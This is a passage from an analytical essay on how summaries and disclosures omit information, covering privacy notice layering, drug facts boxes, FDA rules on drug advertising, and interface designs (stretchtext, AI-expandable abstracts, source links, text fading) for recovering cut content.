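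In the Data Protection Commission's full decision, *WhatsApp Ireland Ltd August 2021* (2021), Commissioner Helen Dixon assessed what information WhatsApp had provided separately from how it had provided it. A company can therefore fail because a fact is missing or because it is too hard to reach. The Journal (2021) quotes her criticism that WhatsApp had put key information in a separate notice behind a single link, and her description of a "needlessly frustrating exercise". According to the law firm Bird & Bird, she also found a lot of text that communicated very little.

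WhatsApp replied that its notice was in line with others in the market. Bird & Bird had some sympathy, noting that neither the European Data Protection Board's own privacy notice nor the Irish regulator's met the standard set in the decision. While appealing, WhatsApp rewrote its European policy. The new version ran to 12,000 words and 35 pages, according to TechRadar's *WhatsApp is changing its European privacy policy after record fine*.

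That is nearly twice the length of the longest policy in the 2008 study, Disney's, which ran to 6,329 words and had a single opt-out link halfway through. A third of its readers answered the opt-out question correctly, the same share as guessing would produce. A longer and better organised policy may well be better for someone who wants a complete account, but it is less clear that it helps someone with a passing question about phone calls.

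### Better first layers

Defenders of layering reply that the format is sound and that these failures come from what the companies put in the first layer. The Google ruling partly supports them, since the Council of State noted that the CNIL had never required the first level to contain everything. Lawyers also kept recommending layers after the WhatsApp decision. Fieldfisher advised companies to consider them, with a linked table of contents, and warned against long unbroken pages and sets of documents that people have to navigate. Lexgo, a legal news site, said that links are acceptable when they add detail to a summary but confuse people when they lead to texts that overlap with it.

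The best evidence for the reply is O'Reilly's 92% on the opt-out link. When the first layer contained a clear statement, the layered format didn't stop readers from understanding it. They did as well as readers of the prose version and took 2.2 minutes, against 3.4.

But a company can do this only for questions it has foreseen. McDonald and colleagues argued that unless one page can cover every topic users care about, a layered notice "effectively hides information and reduces transparency". The first layer of O'Reilly's notice, for example, scored 92% on opting out but 34% on telemarketing. Defenders who propose moving the important things into the first layer are relying almost entirely on that layer, and the company still decides what is important.

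The lower layers may still help people contest cuts, even if few people read them. Few Android users would have reached page 68, but the French regulator did after two associations complained, and it eventually fined Google. This works because a regulator can compel changes.

Requiring a company to answer particular questions also limits its discretion. Privacy Finder did well on telemarketing partly because its underlying codes require a company to state whether it telemarkets, and fixed-form summaries extend that idea to other subjects. Companies still had some discretion. Walmart and O'Reilly had identical opt-out practices, but 51% of readers answered correctly from Walmart's report and 79% from O'Reilly's, which had an extra opt-out link at the end. Microsoft's report contained a free-text remark that the company did not currently telemarket, directly above an automatic statement that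 it might.

The Working Party also suggested showing information at the moment it becomes relevant. For example, a short note beside the box for a customer's telephone number could explain that the shop will use the number only to make contact about the purchase. People who would never open a privacy policy then learn that the shop won't use their number for telemarketing, even if they hadn't thought to ask. This works only if the company is present when the information becomes relevant. A pharmacy that dispensed a man's blood-pressure tablets isn't there to warn him about potassium when he buys it at the supermarket for leg cramps.

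## Drug facts boxes and other fixed-form summaries

A fixed-form summary has the same slots in the same order for every product it covers, and its writer has to fill each one. The nutrition panel on packaged food is one example, and some investment products have similar summaries. A layered privacy notice also has standard headings, but its writer has much more choice about what to put under them than the writer of a drug facts box, who has to fill in figures such as the share of patients who became dizzy.

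The designer of a fixed form still has to judge which information is important, but does so once for every product, usually before knowing which answers will embarrass which manufacturer. If the form leaves out something important, however, every summary will lack it. Without a slot for storage, for example, the van driver won't learn from any drug's summary that he should take his tablets indoors.

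### Inside the drug facts box

In *The Drug Facts Box* (2013), Schwartz and Woloshin, two physicians at Dartmouth College, describe a one-page form they designed to summarize a prescription drug's benefits and side effects for one particular use. A drug that treats three conditions therefore needs three forms. Their example is Abilify, an antipsychotic that doctors also prescribe alongside an antidepressant when the antidepressant alone hasn't helped enough. The form's figures come from two identical six-week trials in which patients on an antidepressant added either Abilify or a placebo.

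| Part of the box | Content for Abilify |
|---|---|
| What the drug is for | Major depression that persists on an antidepressant |
| Who might consider it | Adults who already take an antidepressant |
| Benefits, with and without the drug | Depression scores improved by 3 points more than on placebo, on a 60-point scale. An extra 11 in 100 patients had a clinically important response |
| Side effects, with and without the drug | Severe restlessness in 25% of patients on Abilify and 4% on placebo. An extra 4 in 100 gained a substantial amount of weight |
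| Warnings and uncertainty | A small increase in suicidal thoughts and behaviour among young adults, and some uncommon but life-threatening side effects |

The core of a drug facts box is the comparison between people who take the drug and people who don't. WNYC's *How Well Does A Drug Work?* describes a box for the sleeping pill Lunesta, with one column for the drug and another for a sugar pill. Even the full blood-pressure leaflet has no figures for people not taking the tablet. It lists dizziness in about 1 in 10 people in the first week, but if 1 in 20 would have been dizzy anyway, the tablet causes only half of those cases.

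Whoever fills in a box still has to make choices, such as which trials to use, which outcomes to report and whether to give averages or percentages. The physicians Schwartz and Woloshin wrote a handbook to make these choices transparent and repeatable. Seven medical reviewers at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medicines regulator, tried it out in October 2007 by drafting their own boxes, and Schwartz and Woloshin revised it afterwards.

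The consumer version uses the longest and largest late-stage trial that measured outcomes patients care about, while the version for physicians covers all the late-stage trials. The Abilify box also highlights the "most important" side effects, so someone has ranked them. An outsider can use the handbook to check that ranking against published rules, which a reader of the five-sentence rewrite can't do. But the box doesn't list what was cut, so a patient can't tell from it which side effects were left out.

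### Two labels that look similar

The drug facts box helps people decide whether to take a medicine. It is easy to confuse with the "Drug Facts" label on US over-the-counter medicines, which helps people use a medicine safely without a doctor. The label also has fixed headings, including active ingredients, purpose, uses, warnings, directions and other information, but it gives no figures for how often the medicine works. Its "purpose" heading gives the type of medicine, such as "antacid".

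The "Highlights" section, written for doctors, opens a prescription drug's long professional label, the prescribing information, and condenses it to about half a page. It includes an omission flag, a standard sentence warning that the Highlights don't include everything a prescriber needs. Section numbers beside the entries show where to find the details. The Highlights are a first layer in the strict sense because the full label comes immediately after them.

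The four facts missing from the blood-pressure rewrite would fare differently in each form. (Blood-pressure tablets need a prescription, so the over-the-counter column is hypothetical.)

| Missing fact | Drug facts box | Over-the-counter label | Highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| No potassium supplements | No place in the data table | Under warnings | Under drug interactions |
| Never double a missed dose | Unlikely | Probably under directions | Unlikely |
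| Store below 25 °C | Unlikely | Under other information | Unlikely |
| Kidney test after two weeks | In versions with a row for monitoring | No obvious place | Probably under warnings and precautions |

None of the three reliably keeps all four. The box is the least useful of the three for the man with leg cramps, because its central table records what happened to people in trials, and a trial of the tablet alone gives him no information about adding potassium.

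A slot can also mislead readers by looking complete when it isn't. FDA's *Completed Research Projects* describes findings suggesting that, in the drug interactions section of prescribing information, readers may mistake a long list of examples for a complete one. Readers could make the same mistake with an incomplete list of what a rewriter cut.

### The two trials of 2009

Schwartz, Woloshin and H. Gilbert Welch tested the box in two national randomised trials, published in 2009. Participants in both saw advertisements for two competing drugs. The control group also saw the standard "brief summary", the page of small print that accompanies prescription drug advertisements in US magazines. The other group saw drug facts boxes instead. Wiencke explains in *Drug info boxes contain "just the facts, ma'am"* that the drug names were invented but the data were real.

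One trial concerned heartburn and had 231 participants aged 35 to 70, of whom 109 saw the boxes and 122 saw the standard material, according to HealthDay's *Ads Featuring 'Drug Facts Box' Help Educate Consumers*. One of the two heartburn drugs clearly worked better. The other trial compared a statin and a blood thinner for preventing heart disease.

| Outcome | Drug facts box | Standard summary |
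|---|---|---|
| Heartburn: rated the better drug "a lot more effective" | 70% | 8% |
| Heartburn: chose the better drug | 68% | 31% |
| Heart disease: knew how much the statin cut heart-attack risk | 72% | 9% |

In the heart disease trial, 65% of the control group overestimated the statin's benefit by a factor of ten or more.

These differences are huge, but the control group had little chance of answering the questions about benefit because the standard summary gave no figures for it. The trials therefore show that people can use such figures when they get them, but not that a box conveys them better than a plain paragraph would. The result on choosing a drug is more impressive, since people had to apply what they had read. Even so, about a third of those with the boxes didn't choose the better drug, and the choice was hypothetical.

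Other studies support the claim that most people can read the table. Schwartz and Woloshin report that in one study of 203 participants, 97% read percentages from it correctly. In another, 274 people saw a box with nine rows and two columns of data on the breast-cancer drug tamoxifen. On average, they answered four out of five questions correctly.

Two later trials, each with 2,944 people, tested features of the box. One found that percentages alone worked as well as percentages combined with frequencies (such as "5 in 100"), and sometimes better. The other added brief explanations of what a drug's evidence leaves uncertain. When people were told that lowering cholesterol is not the same as preventing heart attacks, 71% chose a drug shown to prevent heart attacks, compared with 59% without that explanation. When they were told that new drugs have a short safety record, 53% chose an older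 drug over an equally effective new one, compared with 34% without the warning.

The researchers counted the older drug as the better choice. That seems right to sceptics of me-too drugs and to most cautious patients, but it is a judgment about what matters, because it ranks a long safety record above whatever might attract someone to the new drug.

In all these experiments, the researchers showed people the box and asked questions about it. The results are therefore relevant to the fourth premise, that readers can tell what matters to them, but the experiments did not measure how many people would look at a box folded into a packet.

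### When the full text has gaps

US drug companies write their drugs' labels, which the FDA reviews and approves. In 2013, Abilify's label described the drug as "superior to placebo" at reducing depression scores but didn't give the size of the effect. The two physicians found the 3-point difference in the FDA's own review documents, which always contain the trial data on benefits and harms.

Other omissions from drug labels are more worrying. The label for the cancer drug Zometa warned that an unapproved 8 mg dose harms the kidneys but omitted that the death rate in the trials rose from 19% to 33% at that dose. When the FDA approved a 23 mg dose of the dementia drug Aricept, the label didn't mention that both the medical and statistical reviewers had recommended against approval.

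Some of these omissions follow FDA guidance, which recommended less detail when a new drug's effects are typical of its class, or when results on a rating scale don't readily translate into clinical practice. This advice has some merit, since few patients know what 3 points on a depression scale feel like. Schwartz and Woloshin reply that the FDA should translate the result into meaningful terms or admit that the effect may not be clinically important. Their reply seems better, because a doctor who reads only "superior to placebo" may easily imagine an effect much larger than 3 points out of 60.

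Doctors could find figures in the journal articles, but on graphs that showed only 10 of the scale's 60 points. Both abstracts described Abilify as "well tolerated", despite the sixfold increase in severe restlessness.

Recoverable deletion has a serious limit because it can't supply information that was missing from the source. A rewriter could shorten the Abilify label and attach a perfect list of cuts, with a link to every original sentence, and the reader still wouldn't learn how well the drug works, because the company left that figure out of the label. The blood-pressure leaflet has the same problem, since it omits how much the tablet lowers blood pressure and whether people who take it have fewer strokes. A drug facts box would expose both gaps because it has a slot for benefits.

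The FDA reviews are public, so a determined reader can recover the missing data. But the reviews typically run to hundreds of pages and are badly organised, which makes this impractical. The drug facts box gives the data to people who would never open a review.

According to Wiencke, an FDA advisory committee unanimously recommended that the agency require the box in print advertisements and package inserts. In the Affordable Care Act, Congress asked the FDA to consider it. The FDA replied that it needed at least three to five more years to decide. Schwartz and Woloshin argued that patients shouldn't have to wait, and that another independent body should do the work if the FDA couldn't. They disclosed a financial interest as co-founders and shareholders of a company, Informulary.

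In 2023, the FDA proposed a different standard page, called Patient Medication Information, to accompany prescription drugs that people take at home. The rule's status in 2026 is uncertain.

### Advertisements that admit to leaving things out

A television advertisement has no room for a full page of data. US rules instead require a "major statement", which covers the drug's main side effects and contraindications (reasons not to take it). The FDA's *Serious and Actionable Risks, Plus Disclosure* (2017) warns that a long statement may bury the important risks or frighten people out of taking medicine they need, while a short one may leave out something that matters.

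The FDA considered a compromise in which a drug advertisement would mention only the serious and actionable risks, followed by an omission flag. Its *Content of Risk Information in the Major Statement* (2017) suggests the wording "This is not a full list of risks and side effects", plus advice to talk to a health care provider and read the patient labelling.

Betts, Boudewyns and colleagues (2018), in *Serious and actionable risks, plus disclosure*, tested this in an online experiment with 1,500 US adults, 500 each with depression, insomnia or high cholesterol. Each person saw one of four versions of an advertisement for a relevant drug. It had either the original risk statement or a shorter one, with or without the flag. Mezher (2017), in *FDA Officials Study Alternative Approach to Presenting Risk Info*, gives the number of risks in each version and the effects of shortening:

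| Group and drug | Risks, original | Risks, shortened | Recall of key risks | Recognition of key risks | Recognition of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression, Abilify | 17 | 8 | Better | Better | Better |
| Insomnia, Lunesta | 11 | 6 | Better | Better | Better |
| High cholesterol, Crestor | 6 | 4 | Better | No significant effect | No significant effect |

"Key risks" are the serious and actionable ones, which both versions included. People who heard fewer risks therefore remembered the key ones better, and shortening helped least for Crestor, whose original list was the shortest. This is good evidence that a long list can make its most important items harder to remember. But the measure doesn't penalize the shorter version for omitting nine Abilify risks. A viewer with reason to fear one of those nine would have been better off with the original.

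The flag did not harm people's processing of risks and benefits. After a correction for response bias, between 63% and 70% recognised it afterwards, depending on the illness group, so roughly a third may not have taken it in. Recognising the flag also doesn't mean acting on it. The questionnaire covered actions that the advertisement might prompt, but people's answers straight after watching an advertisement are at best a guide to whether they will read the labelling.

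Mentioning fewer risks in the shorter versions led viewers to say that they didn't have enough information, according to Pink Sheet's *TV Drug Ads* (2017). That might be a drawback for an advertiser, but it could be a good sign for an omission flag, since people who feel under-informed have a reason to look further.

The FDA's definitions of serious and actionable risks determine what the shortened statement keeps. A serious risk is one that may lead to hospital treatment, lasting disability or a birth defect, or that may need treatment to prevent one of these. An actionable risk is one that patients would know about or recognise and can act on. The FDA's example is an instruction to stop using the product and get immediate help if the face swells. The blood-pressure rewrite left out the instruction to stop using the product, so this rule would have restored it.

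Potassium is a less clear case. The man with leg cramps knows he takes it and can stop, so the risk seems actionable. But the FDA separately asked the public whether advertisements should disclose food and drug interactions at all.

*Stakeholders Weigh FDA Proposal to Limit Risk Info in DTC Advertisements* (Brennan, 2017) reports that industry and pharmacy groups generally supported the plan. The consumer group Public Citizen called the supporting study incomplete, flawed and too narrow. It wanted advertisers to keep disclosing everything the rules required and to give the severe, serious or actionable risks more prominence. That would preserve the information, but the disclosures would stay long, and their length seems to make people forget what they say.

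The FDA's next major rule on these statements, in November 2023, set five standards for presenting them clearly and neutrally. According to the text on govinfo, the rule did not change their content, so it did not introduce the shorter list.

### The dispute over "adequate provision"

US law requires every prescription drug advertisement to contain a brief summary of side effects, contraindications and effectiveness. Magazine advertisements must print it. Mondaq's *FDA Proposes To Eliminate "Adequate Provision" For Broadcast Prescription Drug Advertising* explains that broadcast advertisements can instead give the major statement and make "adequate provision" for people to get the full labelling. In practice, they refer people to a telephone number, a website, a print advertisement and their doctor or pharmacist.

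This is layered disclosure by television, except that viewers have to remember the web address or telephone number after the advertisement has ended.

On 9 September 2025, President Trump ordered action against misleading drug advertisements, and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) announced that it would remove the adequate provision option, which it called a loophole that the FDA had created in 1997 (HHS, 2025). According to Mondaq, the FDA had already written adequate provision into its regulations in 1969, but few companies relied on it until draft guidance in 1997 explained how to comply.

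Advertisers can continue to send viewers elsewhere for the full risks unless a final rule abolishes that option. The government put a proposed rule to do so on its regulatory agenda in July 2026, with publication planned for December. Latham & Watkins expects a comment period of 60 to 90 days after that, according to its *FDA Proposes to Eliminate Adequate Provision Standard for DTC Broadcast Advertising*. Any final decision would probably take a year or more, according to Radio Ink's *FDA Moves Closer to Rule That Could Push Pharma Ads Off Radio* (2026).

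HHS argues that advertisers have reduced vital warnings to a footnote, and that the resulting advertisements distort what doctors prescribe. It cites research in which patients who asked for an advertised drug were about 17 times more likely to get a prescription than those who didn't. That figure alone proves little about cause, because patients who ask may differ in other ways. The Independent Medical Alliance's *Drug Ads Changed Everything* describes firmer evidence from a randomised trial, in which actors posed as patients with a condition for which doctors generally shouldn't prescribe antidepressants. Doctors prescribed an antidepressant 55% of the time when the actors asked for Paxil by name, and 10% of the time when they made no request. The Alliance, which supports the rule, expects full disclosure to reduce television drug advertising sharply.

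Opponents expect the same result and object to it. According to Mondaq, a full summary would take several minutes to read aloud for most drugs, and HHS and the FDA have acknowledged that it would make advertisements "prohibitively long and expensive". The lawyers Levy and Wasserstein (2026), in *Coming Soon*, think the rule could effectively ban broadcast drug advertising. Zywicki (2026) attacks it as a ban in *FDA’s Back-Door Drug Ad Ban Makes Paternalism Great Again*.

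The rule also faces legal objections. Courts protect truthful commercial speech, so the government would have to show that the rule directly advances a substantial interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. Critics also argue that Congress implicitly accepted adequate provision in 2007, when it set standards for the major statement in broadcast advertisements.

Experts in RAPS's *Experts* add that full disclosure could make the advertisements hard for many consumers to understand. Betts and colleagues' results support this concern, since a full summary would be even longer than the risk statements they tested. The proposal therefore looks like a poor way to inform viewers. But that may matter little to its supporters, whose main complaint is that the advertisements create demand for drugs, since an advertisement too long to broadcast would create none. Worst Pills, Best Pills'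 *Public Citizen Petitions the FDA To Ban Direct-to-Consumer Advertising of Prescription Drugs* reports that Public Citizen sought to end the advertisements directly in July 2026 by petitioning the FDA for a complete ban, on the ground that better rules and enforcement can't fix the harms.

Both sides are arguing almost entirely about risks. The law also requires the summary to cover effectiveness, but Schwartz and Woloshin found that the FDA takes this to mean what a drug is for, and that only 13% of the magazine advertisements they had studied gave any figures on benefit. If the FDA keeps that interpretation, an advertiser could read out every side effect on the label and still not have to tell viewers how well the drug works.

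## Summaries that expand in place

Layered privacy notices and television drug advertisements send people elsewhere for the full text. In the 1960s Ted Nelson, who coined the word "hypertext", proposed *stretchtext*, which grows longer or shorter on the screen while the reader stays in the same place. He described it in an unpublished note in 1967 and in a 1970 magazine article, where he argued that computers would let students learn according to their interests.

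### Nelson's throttles

Nelson imagined a screen with two throttles, one to move forwards and backwards through the text and the other to make it longer or shorter by small degrees. In his example, the sentence "It is read from a screen" stretches to "It is read by a user or student from a computer display screen". The longer version also includes the description of stretchtext as "a kind of hypertext", and the short version gives no sign that this was left out.

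Unlike an ordinary link, which replaces the page, stretchtext keeps the existing words on screen, where they become context for the new ones. *Stretch Text* (Bernstein, 2005) quotes the literary scholar George Landow on this point. Because the missing part appears beside the words it qualifies, stretchtext has the same timing advantage that Rule 106 gives the opposing party in court.

Landow, in *Web-Based Stretch-text*, demonstrates a version in which clicking on bold words opens a further passage and clicking again closes it. In both versions the author has to write every word in advance, which is a lot of work, and the computer only stores the passages and shows or hides them. Fok, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Recursively Expandable Abstracts for Directed Information Retrieval over Scientific Papers*, note that stretchtext needs carefully written and structured text, and that few people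 have adopted it.

### No place to click for the kidney test

Suppose the pharmacy put its five-sentence rewrite of the blood-pressure leaflet into Landow's format. A patient who clicks on "It may make you dizzy" sees fact 7, that this happens in the first week, in about 1 in 10 people. Clicking on "Get help if your face swells" adds the instruction to stop the tablets. The rewriter had made both facts vaguer, so a phrase for each remained for the patient to click on.

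No phrase in the rewrite mentions the kidney test (fact 12), so a patient could open every bold phrase and not learn that she has to book one. The pharmacy could attach some deleted facts to other sentences. For example, the warning about missed doses would fit under "Take one every morning with water". But it is hard to see where a patient would look for the kidney test or the storage temperature.

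Researchers who try to detect omissions by machine face the same difficulty, because missing information "leaves no output span to inspect" (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026, *COVERAGE-TRACE*). Gu, Arawjo and colleagues (2024), in *An AI-Resilient Text Rendering Technique for Reading and Skimming Documents*, compare the problem to spam filtering, where nobody can tell from an inbox which genuine messages the filter has removed.

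Nelson's throttle doesn't have this weakness, because it lengthens a whole passage and the reader needn't know where the cuts are. A patient who pulled it far enough would get the kidney test back, along with everything else that was cut, including the parts she was glad to skip.

### Abstracts that expand on request

A language model can write the longer versions on request, so nobody has to write them in advance. *Qlarify* (Fok et al., 2024) expands the abstracts of scientific papers this way. A model underlines phrases that could use more detail. The reader clicks on one, or highlights any other words, and chooses from four questions: "Define", "Expand", "Why" and one the model wrote for that phrase. An answer of up to three sentences appears in an indented block under the sentence. The answer also has underlined phrases, so the reader can expand those too.

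The system stores the full paper in overlapping three-sentence pieces. It retrieves the 12 pieces closest in meaning to the question, and a model writes the answer from them. A quote button beside the answer shows an original paragraph, and the reader can then open the paper at that paragraph. The system chooses the paragraph for its similarity to the finished answer, so it may not be the passage the model relied on.

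The model underlines wording that is vague, dense or full of jargon. This suits content that the abstract states unclearly, but the model can't underline a topic that the abstract never mentions. Fok and colleagues recognise that readers have "latent" needs for relevant details they aren't aware of and so can't easily ask about.

They ran three studies:

| Participants | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
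| 9 researchers | Browse abstracts matched to their interests for 25 minutes | About 21 expansions each, across four papers |
| 275 users | Explore papers from a database conference, with no set task | A median of 2 expansions each |
| 12 researchers | Choose papers for a seminar, with three interfaces in turn | 15.0 questions on average, against 9.6 with a plain question box |

In the third study, participants also spent less time in the papers themselves, about 201 seconds compared with 539 when they had only abstracts and PDFs. They felt more satisfied and thought they had gained more information, but the study didn't test what they had understood or whether they had chosen well.

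Between 72% and 80% of expansions in the three studies began with a phrase the model had underlined. One participant said she "tended to default to whatever was already underlined". Readers can ask about anything, but what the model judges important largely determines what they recover.

### Original words and generated words

Stretchtext returns words the author wrote, while an expandable abstract returns new text, which can lose content again. Fok and colleagues checked 120 expansions from the second study against the papers and found 105 entirely accurate. Seven contained wrong details, such as invented figures. The other eight stated that the paper didn't give certain details, often because the details were in a table the system hadn't processed properly. This second kind of error is especially bad for a reader looking for removed content, who will probably conclude that there is nothing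 to find.

The errors are also hard to spot. The nine researchers in the first study made about 187 expansions. At the same error rate, roughly 23 of those would have been flawed, yet none of the nine explicitly noticed an error. The quote button lets readers check, but users in the second study opened the supporting paragraph for only 14.8% of expansions.

Even an accurate expansion is another summary, because the model has to fit 12 passages into three sentences. For the leaflet, it might expand "It may make you dizzy" to "Some people feel dizzy when they start taking this tablet". This roughly restores the period when dizziness occurs but still omits its frequency. Readers therefore need the quote button to recover the removed content.

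A tool can also expand a text that has no fuller version. *Texterial* (2026) describes a writing tool in which the user stretches a passage and a model elaborates it. In one example, the model adds damp feathers and morning light to a plain account of ducklings hatching, although its instructions are to preserve the meaning. A novelist may want these additions, but stretching "It may make you dizzy" could add plausible advice about standing up slowly that is not in the leaflet.

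Developers can use generated text for the first layer and keep the original underneath. *TreeReader* (2025) presents a scientific paper as cards, with a model-written summary of each section and paragraph, and the reader opens the cards to see the full content. The cards follow the structure of the original, so a paragraph keeps its place on the screen even if its summary is poor. If the leaflet had a separate paragraph about tests, the patient could click on its card to read it. *Ai2 Scholar QA* (2025) applies a similar design to model-written reports on scientific literature. Each section starts as a title, a short summary and the number of sources cited, and the references link to supporting excerpts.

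### Linking phrases to their source

Some designs leave the summary as it is and show the original beside it. *Traceable Text* (Kambhamettu, Flores and Head, 2024) links individual phrases of a summary to passages in its source. For instance, when the reader hovers over "apart from an abnormal heart sound", the system highlights the doctor's words about the heart in the medical note alongside. The system stores both texts and a list of matching passages. GPT-4 writes the summary, splits it into claims and finds the source passage for each, but leaves the source text unchanged.

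The links can be wrong. Medical experts reviewed 159 of them and judged 129 completely correct, 18 slightly off in meaning and 12 incorrect. Some of the incorrect links led to only one of two relevant sentences, so a reader who followed them would miss part of the relevant original text.

The researchers tested the design with 21 people, whose median age was 60, and analysed the results of the 20 who finished. Participants answered questions about medical notes and their summaries, and had links for half of the questions. They had to select every correct option out of five, so guessing would succeed about 3% of the time.

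| Summaries | Correct with links | Correct without links |
|---|---|---|
| Containing errors | 70% | 12.5% |
| Checked by experts | 90% | 75% (difference not significant) |

With the faulty summaries, people also answered faster when they had links, averaging 1.8 minutes instead of 2.9. The 12.5% is striking because these readers also had the full original note on the same screen. It helped them little without links to the right line.

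But the errors in these summaries were contradictions and unsupported additions, so the experiment doesn't show that links help people find omissions. A link has to start from a phrase in the summary, so the omitted kidney test would have no link. Two participants did find source passages they wanted to understand that the summary hadn't covered.

The design also lets the reader hold down the Option key to highlight every source passage linked to the summary. Passages that aren't highlighted were probably left out. On the leaflet, these would be the sentences about potassium, missed doses, storage and the kidney test. Readers who know about the feature can use it as an omission flag, but only for passages that were cut entirely. The sentence about dizziness would be highlighted even though the rewrite had lost the "1 in 10".

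A reader can also find an omission by comparing two summaries. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) describes an interface for lawyers that puts two summaries of the same testimony side by side and highlights each piece of information that appears in only one. Comparing the leaflet's rewrite with a second one would reveal the missing kidney test only if the second one had kept it.

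More recent studies suggest that showing people the source affects their opinions more reliably than their actions. In *Attribution Gradients* (2025), readers can expand citations in an AI answer to see excerpts and further evidence in the same view. Participants' revisions suggested they had taken in more information than with the baseline. By contrast, *PaperTrail* (2026) reports that 26 researchers trusted AI answers less when an interface matched individual claims with evidence, but edited the text much as they did with ordinary citations. The paper attributes this to time pressure, slow responses and a complicated interface.

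The eight participants in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) found long passages hard to interpret, even when they contained only what was needed to support the answer. When passages were insufficient or missing, participants often went back to keyword search, which doesn't help a patient who doesn't know to search for "kidney".

### Fading words instead of removing them

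Gu and colleagues' system keeps the whole original text visible, so readers don't need to restore any words. It shows less important words in lighter grey, and the words left in black still form grammatical sentences.

To choose the shades, the system asks GPT-4 to delete words that add little to a paragraph, without changing or adding any. It makes this request eight times, undoes any rewording, and scores the results for closeness in meaning, length, lack of paraphrase and grammar. It then repeats the process on the best result until none of the eight attempts deletes anything more. Words deleted in the first round appear in the lightest grey, and words that were never deleted stay black. The system therefore only needs to store the original text and a shade for each word. The reader can turn the fading on or off but has nothing to expand.

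In a preliminary study, 18 people each read three passages of about 450 words from the GRE, a US graduate admissions test, and answered four questions on each. They saw one passage as plain text, one with fading, and one with fading and a slider that could hide the lighter words, much like Nelson's throttle. A person checked and corrected the model's choices. With the slider, people answered an average of about 0.75 more questions correctly than with plain text. With fading alone, they answered about 0.5 more correctly, which wasn't a statistically significant gain, but they finished in 7.9 minutes instead of 9.3.

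The researchers dropped the slider anyway, because it had distracted some readers in early trials and offered no significant advantage over fading alone. They also thought readers should be able to see on the page when the model had wrongly faded a detail, which readers can't do once they have hidden it.

A second group of 18 tested the fully automatic version. They scored higher than with plain text and took about 8 minutes, roughly a minute less. They also tried an older method that fades common words and leaves rare ones dark. It faded a similar share of the words, but they scored worse with it than with plain text. Misjudging which words matter can therefore lower readers' scores even when no text is removed. Both groups were small and made up of fluent English readers from university mailing lists, so the results may not apply to patients with limited reading skills.

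Applied to the leaflet, the designs would treat a blurred fact and a deleted one quite differently:

| Design | How common the dizziness is (fact 7) | The kidney test (fact 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Clickable phrases | Behind "dizzy" | Unreachable, unless the author attaches it to another phrase |
| Throttle | Returns as the text lengthens | Returns as the text lengthens |
| Expandable abstract | Behind "dizzy", in a model's words | Returns only if the patient asks about tests |
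| Phrase links to the source | Lights up from "dizzy" | In the source alongside, without a link |
| Fading | On the page, perhaps in grey | On the page, perhaps in grey |

Fading works best here, but it saves no space and leaves every difficult word in place. It would not give patients the single A4 sheet that many of them want, or help a lay reader understand "acute/chronic". Grey type also suggests that a sentence is safe to skip, much as "details omitted" does.

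Lawyers, who have to care about exact wording, seem to like faded text. In *Interface Design to Support Legal Reading and Writing* (2025), an interview study with legal experts, ten of the participants who compared faded text with AI summaries preferred the faded text, and four preferred the summaries. One said the faded text gave them more control. But several participants also wanted to collapse the less important text and expand it when needed, which would bring back the kind of control that Gu and colleagues had removed. A lawyer who collapses a clause herself knows that something is hidden there, but she can't tell whether it matters without opening it.

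## What counts as a cut, and which cuts a list should name

A list of cuts can include the missing kidney test even though no phrase in the rewrite leads to it. But whoever compiles the list, by hand or with software, must first decide what counts as one cut and which cuts to list. These decisions are harder for most texts than for the blood-pressure leaflet, which is short and has its twelve facts already numbered.

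### Words, sentences and facts

The smallest practical unit for identifying cuts is the word. In *Automated Feedback Loops to Protect Text Simplification*, Nandiraju, Leroy and colleagues (2025) looked for missing words in 50 rheumatology texts that GPT-4 had simplified. Their software counted a word as missing if it occurred at least twice in the original and at most once in the simplified version. They also tried biomedical entities, such as the names of diseases and drugs, and counted one as missing if the software found it only in the original.

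On the leaflet, the word rule would miss the potassium warning if the leaflet mentions potassium only once. The entity rule would probably catch potassium, but not the lost instruction to stop the tablets, which contains no medical name. It could also raise a *false alarm*, which means listing something the rewrite still contains. For example, it might list "hypertension" as lost when the rewriter had only replaced it with "high blood pressure".

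Whole sentences are easier to handle than separate facts. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for omissions in AI-written summaries of hospital stays by going through the doctors' notes sentence by sentence. Software splits a note into the same sentences every time, and each sentence keeps the note's own wording. Splitting notes into separate facts requires a language model, which can drop or alter clinical details.

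The drawback is that a summary can keep part of a sentence and drop the rest. The system gives each sentence one of three labels: directly included in the summary, indirectly related to it, or not related. Indirectly related sentences support a claim in the summary but add a value, timing or method that the summary lacks. The system lists only the unrelated sentences. It would label the leaflet's sentence about dizziness as indirectly related, so the list would not include the lost "1 in 10".

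Many researchers prefer the *atomic fact*, a single statement that a checker can mark as present or absent on its own, but they don't agree on how small it should be. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) follows the philosopher Bertrand Russell and divides sentences until each unit gives one property of a thing or one relation between two things. By that rule, "Have a kidney test after two weeks" contains at least two facts. *Molecular Facts* (2024) cites a comparison in which one method found an average of 20.2 facts per biography and another found 32.9.

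The best size may depend on the reader. When a consumer text lists drowsiness, dizziness and confusion as side effects, *MedSNIP* (2026) counts each as a separate fact. In a clinical case description, it normally counts a whole sentence as one fact, even if the sentence contains a chain of causes. This seems sensible, since a professional driver may care only about the drowsiness, while a doctor following a diagnosis needs the whole chain.

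The hardest losses to count are qualifications, the conditions and limits attached to a fact that otherwise survives. Examples are "acute/chronic" in the abstract about arm exercise and "as it is used in the SAA" in the dispute over "forthwith". For the leaflet, a list has four entries if it includes only wholly missing sentences, six if it includes missing or blurred facts, and seven if it counts every lost qualification separately. The seventh entry is there because the sentence about dizziness lost both its time period and its frequency.

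### A loss as a question

Trienes and colleagues define a loss by a question that readers can answer from the original but can't answer, or can answer only vaguely, from the simplified text. A complete entry links the loss to both texts and includes a plain-language answer to the question. A loss has no preset size, so the linked passage in the original can be anything from a word to several paragraphs.

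The question has to make sense to someone who has seen only the simplified text. For the arm exercise abstract, an acceptable question is "On what timeframes does EMS improve training?" (EMS is electrical stimulation of the legs). The researchers reject "Did EMS improve training in acute and chronic applications?" because only someone who had read the original would think to ask it.

This rule suits readers who don't know what they are missing, but it can hide the word that would catch their attention. Someone following it might write "Is there anything I shouldn't take with this tablet?" The man with leg cramps would be more likely to stop at the word "potassium", which appears only in the answer. If the list hides answers behind a click, he may not see that word.

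### What 104 abstracts lost

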